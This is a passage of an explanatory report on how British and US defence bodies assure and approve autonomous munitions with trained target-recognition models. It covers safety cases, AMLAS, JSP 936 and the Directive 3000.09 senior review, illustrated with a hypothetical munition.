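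The Army brings the strands together in materiel release, the decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to units. As of October 2023, Schumeg and Werner list questions such as these:

- Has the programme identified the hazards to soldiers, civilians and equipment, and has it reduced them or had someone accept them?
- Does the weapon meet its requirements, and how will it work in an operational setting?
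- Is it reliable enough for its missions?
- Has anyone assessed the software, and how will the Army support it after fielding?

Programmes answer the boards' questions with a safety confirmation from the Army's evaluators, a signed acceptance of mishap risk, a statement on software quality, and certificates from specialist boards, including one for fuzes. None of these documents is specific to a trained model, and none of the questions is about training data. Programmes have to present evidence about the recognition model in their answers to the general questions, which is why Schumeg and Werner want them to think about release requirements and data early in design.

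The Army changed this process in mid-2026, giving the release decision to its portfolio acquisition executives, who are also responsible for delivering the equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* says the change will speed up delivery without lowering standards. Before the change, the Army ran a pilot with 26 programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (2026). Each programme weighed factors such as urgency, complexity and the number of items to be fielded, then chose the requirements that applied to it from a library.

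The Army compared these programmes with a control group and reported less paperwork, quicker decisions and better cooperation with safety and test staff. These results do not show whether the lighter process catches as many dangerous faults. Studying 26 programmes over six months could hardly have shown that, because the most serious faults are rare.

A fair argument for the change is that an official who answers for both delay and risk has to weigh the two, whereas a separate board may consider only the risk. But the official also has a schedule to keep, and has unusual discretion over a weapon with a trained model because the standard sets no tasks specific to such models. Much will depend on what programmes now agree with safety and test staff, early in development, about the evidence a release will need. If the agreement for the example munition doesn't mention pictures of civilian vehicles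 in February, nobody is obliged to collect them.

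## How is the evidence put into a safety case?

By the time the example munition reaches a safety board, its makers might have a proof about the search clock, an error rate for the recognition model, results from a few dozen test firings, and certificates. A safety case is the written argument that connects this evidence to the conclusion that the weapon is acceptably safe, which no single item shows by itself. British defence organises its safety work around this argument, whereas MIL-STD-882E organises it around hazards and the people who accept each risk.

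### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the munition is acceptably safe to use in its stated operating conditions". The evidence consists of test reports, proofs, inspections and records. The argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what that reasoning accepts without proof. Counter-evidence is any evidence against the claim, such as a failed trial.

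People writing a safety case are most tempted to leave out the counter-evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, tells them to look for it by trying to make the system misbehave. If they find none, the guide says, "then we probably haven't looked hard enough". A team learns less from testing the system on thousands of easy pictures without an error than from spending a week photographing difficult cases, such as harvesters in snow.

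Dstl also separates evidence about the process from evidence about the product. Records showing that two people checked every label are process evidence, and the trained model's error rate is product evidence. A safety case normally needs both, because a careful process can still produce a bad model and a good test result covers only what the testers tried.

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Its main symbols are:

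- a rectangle for a goal, which is a claim;
- a parallelogram for a strategy, which explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones;
- a circle for a solution, which is an item of evidence;
- a box with rounded ends for context, such as the operating conditions;
- an oval for an assumption or a justification;
- a small diamond under any goal that nobody has supported yet.

In the diagram, arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, so a reader can follow them from the top claim to a particular test report. This makes gaps in the support easier to find, but the argument can still be bad even if the diagram is tidy.

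### A fragment for the example munition

This is one branch of a possible safety case, from top to bottom. The figures are invented.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The munition is acceptably safe to use in its stated operating conditions. |
| Context | The conditions include farmland and woodland, by day and night, in all seasons. |
| Strategy | Argue separately about each hazard on the programme's list. |
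| Goal | At most 1 flight in 100 ends in an attack on a civilian vehicle. |
| Assumption | The munition examines at most 40 civilian vehicles per flight, and its errors are independent. |
| Goal | The recognition model accepts at most 1 in 4,000 civilian vehicles as a target. |
| Solution | In a test on 12,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, the model accepted none. |

Other branches would lead to the proofs about the search clock and the marked area. In this branch, with 12,000 independent trials and no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/12,000, or 1 in 4,000. Over 40 vehicles, that gives a chance of error of just under 1 per cent per flight. This arithmetic is sound, so an assessor would challenge the assumptions behind it.

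The pictures may not be independent. If they show 600 vehicles photographed 20 times each, and the model treats all the pictures of one vehicle alike, there were only 600 trials. The upper bound then rises from 1 per cent of flights to 18 per cent.

The test may also have too few pictures of the conditions that matter. The stated context includes all seasons, but suppose only 240 of the pictures show snow. Those pictures alone can't rule out an attack on a civilian vehicle in as many as 39 per cent of flights over snow, even if they are all independent. The makers could collect more winter pictures or remove winter from the claim.

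The figure of 40 vehicles needs a source too. On a busy road the munition might examine 100, which raises the bound to 2.5 per cent. The limit of 1 flight in 100 also needs justification, since an inventory of 1,000 rounds could meet it and still attack civilian vehicles ten times.

The test result may not carry over to the weapon if the testers ran the 12,000 pictures on an office computer or through last month's version of the model. Dstl warns that the hardware on a fielded system may store numbers less precisely than the hardware used for training.

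Finally, the assessor would look for what is missing. An army ambulance and a friendly tank are not civilian vehicles, so this branch does not cover them. If an earlier version of the model accepted two harvesters as targets during a February trial, that result belongs in the safety case, with an explanation of what changed afterwards and the evidence that the change worked.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

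The fragment goes straight from an error limit to a test result, but a real safety case also has to explain where the limit, the data and the model came from. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a reusable GSN pattern for arguing from it.

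1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements of the whole system and decide which ones the learned component has to meet. For the example munition, the guards take area and time, and the recognition model gets the task of telling tanks from buses. AMLAS relies on somebody having analysed the system's hazards first.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns that task into requirements that a model can meet, covering performance and robustness. "Do not attack buses" becomes an error limit for buses at each range, angle and degree of concealment.
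3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain, collects it and checks it. Separate sets serve for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, record the reasons for their design choices and test it on data they did not train on.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the finished model on data that the developers have not seen. They can add formal proofs where a property is exact enough.
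6. **Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the system, test it there, and provide for wrong inputs and outputs in use.

The stages repeat. If verification turns up a weakness in woodland, the team may have to return to the data or the requirements.

The third and sixth stages are probably the hardest for a munition. At the data stage, the team has few pictures of enemy vehicles. At deployment, it has to provide for wrong inputs in a weapon that may have no operator to ask and no safe fallback. The second stage is hard for any model that interprets pictures, and no requirement for the model can settle a case like the surrendered crew's tank. The team has to return to the first stage and address that case by limiting where and when the commander may use the weapon.

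AMLAS is useful to an assessor because each stage produces a claim they can challenge, including claims about data that a test score alone would not reveal. It does not specify acceptable error rates.

### What Britain requires, and who signs

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) sets requirements for contractors. It is Issue 8 of Part 1 of Defence Standard 00-056, the British standard for the safety of defence systems. Issue 8 changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall". A project can still agree to drop or change clauses, but it must record the changes in a compliance matrix.

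Each risk to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost. If a risk is tolerable only when ALARP, the project follows good practice and keeps reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose another month of winter data collection could halve the example munition's attacks on civilian vehicles. The makers would have to do it even if the munition already met the limit of 1 flight in 100, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.

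Contractors supply the argument and evidence, but only an accountable person in the ministry can judge that the risk is ALARP and tolerable. There can be two such judgements. The official who buys the weapon relies on an acquisition safety case, which may draw on smaller cases for the weapon's parts. The person responsible for operating it then considers how the actual use differs from what that case assumed, such as a winter deployment when the case assumed summer farmland, and may need a separate operating case.

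The standard defines safety in terms of harm to people, including the ministry's employees and the general public. This definition is wide enough to cover a farmer in the marked area, but the introduction bases the duty on British employers' law, which doesn't apply overseas. Ministry policy overseas is to match the outcomes British law would require, so far as reasonably practicable. It is less clear how this applies to civilians near a lawful target in wartime.

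According to the Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, a safety case should also show, before fielding, that current activities, including trials, can go ahead safely. A shorter safety case report summarises the argument and evidence for decision-makers.

The Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety independently within the ministry, includes a regulator for ordnance, munitions and explosives. Munition safety cases get further scrutiny from a specialist Ordnance Safety Review Panel, which examines them independently of the project team. The accountable person still judges whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

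#### JSP 936

The rules specific to AI are in Joint Service Publication 936. Version 1.1 of its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the latest public version, and the ministry's own two-year limit for reviewing it ran out in November 2026. For a recognition model, the main evidence it requires is:

- a clear statement of the operating conditions, with performance targets shown to a level of confidence that matches the risk;
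- separate data for training, testing and verification, with a record of where the data came from;
- results across the operating conditions, including their edges;
- safe behaviour on inputs from outside those conditions;
- after an update, tests of both the old behaviour and the new.

The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The ministry took those four properties from research by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, two of whom also worked on AMLAS, so evidence gathered for either the ministry's requirements or AMLAS should meet much of the other. A project must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces and include them in the wider safety case. If the software is so difficult to assure that too much risk remains, the project must not use AI.

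Under JSP 936, who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk rating, which is separate from the ALARP judgement. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, approves uses rated severe or critical, or refers them to ministers in exceptional cases. Uses rated major go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. The service or other organisation concerned can approve those rated moderate or minor. AI in weapons gets special attention, but not every such project automatically needs approval at the highest level.

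The rating is based on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. A project team that overestimates its safeguards may therefore get a lower risk rating and a more junior approver. An assessor should check the claims about safeguards before accepting the level of approval.

JSP 936 also lets teams argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. The comparison is sensible if someone has measured the older method. For the example munition, this would mean testing how often human operators mistake harvesters for tanks when given the same pictures and amount of time as the AI.

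The ministry's cover note calls the publication an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate. Performance must also be monitored at an "appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* suggests that contracts do not yet include this duty. An appropriate rate is also hard to define for a single-use munition without a data link.

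### A claims-based framework for American defence AI

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's chief AI office, propose a similar process in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). It is built on assurance cases, which have the same form as safety cases but cover more than safety. The top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.

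The process has three phases. The programme first describes the system, breaks the top claim into smaller ones and agrees what evidence each will need. It then runs assessments, fixes the problems they reveal and builds the case until the relevant people accept it. Once the system is fielded, the programme monitors it and reassesses it at intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. Retraining the model counts as a modification that the programme must manage.

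Kapusta and colleagues take their definitions of hazard, mishap and risk from MIL-STD-882E but widen "harm" to include damage to the mission. A missed tank therefore counts as a harm, so the same safety case has to cover both missed tanks and buses mistaken for targets. This makes it harder for a team to lower one error rate by raising the other and hide the increase.

The broader scope should also expose faults that no specialist office checks for on its own. In the paper's example, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously, so a robot with this flaw passes both reviews.

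The framework sets no acceptable level of risk or performance, and it leaves each programme to choose test methods and assign roles. Existing safety and security documents can serve as evidence, which should save work. But the framework defines "assured" as meaning that the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case, so a persuasive case for a bad munition could meet the definition. The paper reports no trial on a real system, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework.

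### Does a safety case make anyone safer?

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a munition is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and urged engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

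The critics' main example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared and the ministry had accepted in 2005, underestimated that danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. More than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" when BAE Systems handed the work over.

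The Nimrod shows that a safety case can go badly wrong even when the relevant hazard could have been found. It is weaker evidence against the method, since a list of hazards prepared by people with the same assumption might also have failed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, involve the people who operate the equipment more in writing them, and rename them "risk cases".

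One reply to the critics is to include doubts in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, among others, favour recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and either answering each one or admitting that it stands. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added notation for such challenges. In the example munition's case, "the 12,000 pictures show only 600 vehicles" would appear beside the test result, where every reader could see it. This helps only if somebody thinks of the doubt and has no reason to suppress it.

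The argument for independent challenge is that an outsider is more likely to question a safety case. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. Reviewers must also be competent. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people involved in certifying AI-based machinery, notes that auditors need expertise in both safety and data science. It also describes a lack of objective criteria for accepting a case, so two auditors may reach different verdicts. For the example munition, an independent reviewer with the model, a budget and permission to collect new pictures could check the case much more thoroughly than one who only reads the report.

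Other researchers want to quantify confidence. If a top claim needs five supporting claims and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. This calculation is a useful warning against relying on a long chain of individually reassuring claims. But it covers only the written claims, so it would miss a hazard that the safety case's writers never took seriously. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to field a critical system.

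There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and other rules at about the same time, so comparing accident figures from before and after can't isolate their effect. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined real safety cases in 2006 and found enough faulty reasoning to compile a list of common fallacies, but their work doesn't show how often reviewers catch such faults. An experiment could measure this by planting known faults, such as duplicate pictures or a missing winter test, in several safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find with and without a list of doubts to work through.

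## What must be shown in the United States before an autonomous munition is fielded?

The example munition could satisfy a safety board and still not be cleared for the use its makers intend. In the United States, a weapon that selects its own targets usually needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before full development, and from three again before any unit uses it in operations. Directive 3000.09 sets out this review. US policy does not ban such weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have claimed it does.

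### Which edition applies?

As of 4 December 2026, the January 2023 edition of the directive was still the latest publicly known version, three months after the deadline in the White House order of 5 June. The Pentagon was rewriting the directive but had issued nothing by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report.

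The White House said it wanted the update because AI is evolving rapidly, but it did not name any step of the review to keep or drop. A programme approved to develop a munition today may therefore face different rules when it seeks approval to field it.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or those that an operator steers by laser or wire. Every weapon it covers has to go through verification, validation and realistic trials. Autonomous weapons need the senior review as well, with three exceptions:

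- defences that an operator supervises, protecting bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers;
- defences that an operator supervises, protecting uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

All three exceptions apply only to attacks on equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review if they have no autonomous mode. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive, which is the authority, exempts them.

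Exempt programmes are supposed to record the reason for their exemption before development and again before fielding. An assessor should ask to see that record, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the makers intend units to use the weapon rather than on what its software can do.

### The example munition in the flow chart

The Department of Defense reduces these rules to a flow chart of four questions. Suppose the example munition comes in two versions. Crews may release the first only against a particular group of vehicles that an operator has selected. The second searches the marked area for any enemy armour.

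| Question | Semi-autonomous version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, so no senior review | No |
| Does it defend bases or crewed platforms under an operator's supervision? | Not reached | No |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels under an operator's supervision? | Not reached | No |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment? | Not reached | No, so senior review |

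A data link that lets the operator stop an attack would not exempt the second version, because the munition searches for vehicles to attack and does not defend anything.

The two versions could carry identical software, so a programme trying to field its weapon quickly has a reason to call it semi-autonomous. The directive limits this by forbidding combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval. If a unit released the first version against whatever armour was crossing the area, it would be using an unapproved autonomous weapon. Because people under pressure might break this rule, a software lock that prevents the weapon from searching until an operator has marked specific vehicles would be better evidence that it will stay semi-autonomous.

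### Who approves, and what do they verify?

Three officials must approve the start of formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces. Fielding requires a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

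Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Developers can therefore train early models before any of these officials has seen the project. Fielding means any operational use, including that of a prototype, so calling a munition experimental does not exempt it from the second review if a unit is fighting with it.

The directive gives the three officials one shared list of checks at each stage.

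| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls, procedures and training |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within its limits, break off or ask for input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
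| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, and someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Tests | Plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions | Tests assess both, and have shown that programmers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
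| Ethical principles for AI | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The check most relevant to a bus in the marked area comes only at the first stage, before the final recognition model exists. At that stage, the approvers can judge the design and what is promised for it, but not the model's error rate. They can still ask for error rates before fielding, since the tests have to suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. However, the second list does not require them to ask about buses or ambulances in particular.

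The directive requires only that tests "assess" reliability before fielding, whereas they must "have demonstrated" that programmers can correct the software quickly. If thorough tests found that 34 per cent of the example munition's acceptances were wrong, the programme would still meet the reliability requirement as worded. The three officials would then have to decide whether 34 per cent is tolerable, and because the directive gives no figure, their decision would set the standard for that weapon.

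#### What counts as human judgement?

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that means a person confirms every target, it contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control. A 2018 US government paper calls the directive's term "appropriate" flexible and says no single level of judgement suits every case.

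For the example munition, the commander exercises nearly all of that judgement before release, when deciding where to draw the area and whether to fire. Testers could measure it by giving, say, 20 commanders the same reports of enemy armour and adding a bus timetable or news of a surrender for some of them. They would then count how many redraw the area or decline to fire. If most of those given the timetable miss it, the training or the planning display has failed, however good the recognition model is.

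#### Where are the testers?

None of the officials who approve fielding runs the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering evaluates developmental testing but votes only at the first approval stage. At the fielding stage, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons votes instead. DOT&E, the operational test office, has no vote at either stage.

Both offices sit on a working group that advises the approvers, along with lawyers, the chief AI office and parts of the Joint Staff. The approvers therefore receive the testers' findings as advice, which they can overrule. One argument for this arrangement is that test results should be weighed against military need by people who are accountable for both. Under this arrangement, an outside assessor should look for the testers' own report rather than rely on a summary prepared for the vote.

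### Which office supplies which evidence?

The claims and offices below come from the 2023 directive. The evidence is what each claim might require for the example munition.

| Claim | Evidence | Responsible office |
|---|---|---|
| It works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | Error rates for each operating condition, and field trials with decoys and jamming | The armed service tests; DOT&E evaluates weapons under its oversight |
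| It attacks only within its time and area | Proofs about the clock and boundary, and flights that last the full 20 minutes | The service; research and engineering assesses the risk of failure |
| It is safe to store, carry and release | Hazard records and signed acceptances of risk | The service |
| An intruder cannot take it over | Repeated attacks by a red team | The service; the chief AI office monitors cybersecurity |
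| Its AI follows the department's ethical principles | Test results for requirements derived from those principles | Research and engineering and the chief AI office write the requirements |
| Operators know its limits | Results from exercises with trained crews | The service certifies the training |
| It is lawful | A written legal review | The service's lawyers, with the department's General Counsel |
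| Someone will notice when conditions change | A monitoring plan with named staff and triggers for new tests | The service, with research and engineering and DOT&E |

The last claim may be the hardest to support for a munition that destroys itself. Even in less difficult projects, there may be no one responsible for supporting it. According to KJZZ, three of the ten officials in the congressional auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects after deployment.

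### What operational tests have to cover

The directive's testing rules apply however a programme acquires its weapon, and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, attack the software repeatedly to find security weaknesses, and check that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness.

DOT&E sets standards for realistic operational tests and approves the test plans of the largest programmes and of others it has chosen to oversee. A service must still test a cheap munition outside that group, but it does not need DOT&E to approve the plan. Manual 5000.101 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI. The department cut DOT&E's staff in 2025, so the office can examine fewer plans closely, and testing probably depends more on the services' own testers.

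A trial of the example munition could test several of these requirements together. A team playing the enemy changes its camouflage after the first week, and the munition starts failing to recognize tanks. Testers then time how long programmers take to photograph the new camouflage, retrain the model and load it. The directive requires rapid reprogramming but sets no time limit. Retraining might take two days, and showing that the new model accepts no more buses as targets than the old one might take six weeks. The approvers need both figures, because a unit told only the first may expect a tested update within days.

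### Which changes require another review?

A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. A weapon that was never autonomous also needs the review if it is modified to select its own targets.

Suppose the officials approved the example munition for summer farmland. Using it in snow would change its operating environment, and retraining it for snow would change the algorithm, so the case for a new review is strong. If the original approval covered "European terrain in all seasons", the same retraining might not require a new review. Programmes therefore have an incentive to ask for broad approval. The officials can limit the approval to conditions for which there are test results.

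Changes too small to require a new review still need testing. After initial operational testing, the service must check that each change leaves critical safety features intact. Tests must also identify any new operating state. Changes to the state transition matrix, a table of which states can follow which, may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

This rule suits conventional software better than a trained model. Suppose the example munition has five states (waiting, searching, tracking, attacking and aborting), so the matrix has 25 entries. Adding a sixth state, circling, increases the total to 36, and testers can see which 11 are new. But retraining the recognition model may leave all 25 entries unchanged, even if the munition now goes from searching to attacking when it detects a bus.

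The Congressional Research Service reads the rule more broadly and gives machine learning as an example of something that changes a system's operating state. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, which is loose enough to allow that reading. A programme could avoid the argument by agreeing with its testers in advance that every new set of weights is a change that requires testing.

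The presidential memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company or other body can modify an AI system on which US forces depend without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A supplier would therefore need approval before sending a retrained model to the front, but that approval would not be evidence that the new model works.

### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver removes the two approvals and their lists of checks, but not the directive's separate requirements for testing, system safety and a legal review by the service. A munition fielded under a waiver should therefore still have test results, although three senior officials may not have examined them.

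The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days of its issue. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The notice is unclassified, but the department can put details in a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

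These notices allow Congress to question a waiver but not to prevent one. A unit could fire every round it has before the defence committees receive the notice. A separate law requires the department to report to those committees each year until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well.

### Has any weapon passed?

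No weapon is publicly known to have passed the review. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official working on the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

Officials became less open after that. In January 2023, campaigners asked the Pentagon how it had used the process in the past, and it said it could not comment on specific weapons. Breaking Defense contrasted this with a much clearer statement from 2019. By October 2023, refusing to discuss which weapons were under review had become almost standard practice, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still reported that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether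 the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons.

The lack of public information means there could have been no approvals or several. Either way, there is no public example of evidence that the three approvers accepted as sufficient. A programme manager preparing the case for the example munition would have to learn the standard from the working group, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict.

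### The push for speed in 2026

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 change to the joint targeting doctrine, which guides how US forces choose what to attack. The change was made without public notice. Under the new text, AI is expected to start some actions while people monitor it. The text says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The doctrine does not alter the directive's review, but it suggests that more weapons will need one.

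#### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules:

- Commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
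- Lawyers should finish a weapon's review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials must accept relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government when the threat is the same.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues.

Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to Hegseth's office. The memo does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which seems to reprint the announcement by the Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary name). Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled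 counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of the memo.

The memo does not cover the example munition, which attacks vehicles on the ground, but its rules help show what faster approval would mean for weapons with trained software. Sharing test results is sensible if the conditions match, since it gives each service more trials than it could pay for alone. The rule on repeated safety reviews is riskier, because only testing the new model can show whether retraining has created a new risk. Officials therefore need some test results before they can decide that no review is necessary.

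Requiring officials to sign an explanation for each refusal may stop them from blocking useful equipment out of habit. But it also makes refusing more work than approving, unless the person who accepts the risk has to give reasons too.

#### A new command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the team's memo.

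The reorganisation also affects who does the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the department's office for unmanned systems is expected to handle developmental testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining those three jobs would bring testers closer to the soldiers who use the weapons, but it would also put them in the same organisation as the people who have promised a delivery date.

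Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their October letter: "These new systems will not be declared ready on paper." But combat performance cannot be the evidence for a first fielding decision, because under the directive, sending a prototype autonomous munition into combat is itself fielding and requires the approvals or a waiver beforehand.

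Some new rules of 2026 favour speed over checking, but the instructions on AI-assisted programming, in force since 8 September, treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must review any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record which models and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If the makers of the example munition use an AI tool to write the search clock, the code would need the same kind of scrutiny as handwritten code.

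### Bills to put the review into law

The department can rewrite or withdraw its directive. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed a law that would make a similar review harder to remove. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), repeats much of the directive's text but changes who decides and for how long.

| | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
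|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides before fielding | Three officials | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | No fixed limit | Three years |
| DOT&E's role | Sets standards; evaluates weapons under its oversight | Ensures that every covered weapon meets the testing rules |
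| Weapons approved or exempted earlier | Keep that status unless they change substantially | Need a new review |

The bill would give the decision to the official who already oversees developmental testing, which would fix one weakness of the present review. It would also remove two of the three people who could object. The three-year limit on approval is an improvement, but it could have little effect on a frequently updated weapon. A munition that received a new model every month would go through 36 versions before its approval expired. The bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" as already approved, without defining how similar a retrained model must be. DOT&E would have to cover weapons it does not now oversee, with the staff left after the 2025 cut.

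The example munition would find it especially hard to meet the bill's requirement that personnel "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, because nobody can monitor it once the data link fails. The bill allows an exception if the Secretary of Defense reviews the weapon and finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The Secretary must then notify the defence committees, and any one of them can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. That would give Congress a power it lacks under the waiver rules. The review would also require comparing the munition with a similar weapon under continuous supervision, which programmes seldom have a reason to do.

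Neither this bill nor the annual defence authorisation act for 2027 was publicly known to have become law by 4 December 2026. Negotiators were still working on a final version of the act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with the defence spending bill. The Senate committee's draft would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests. Only the Senate version contains this provision, according to National Law Review.

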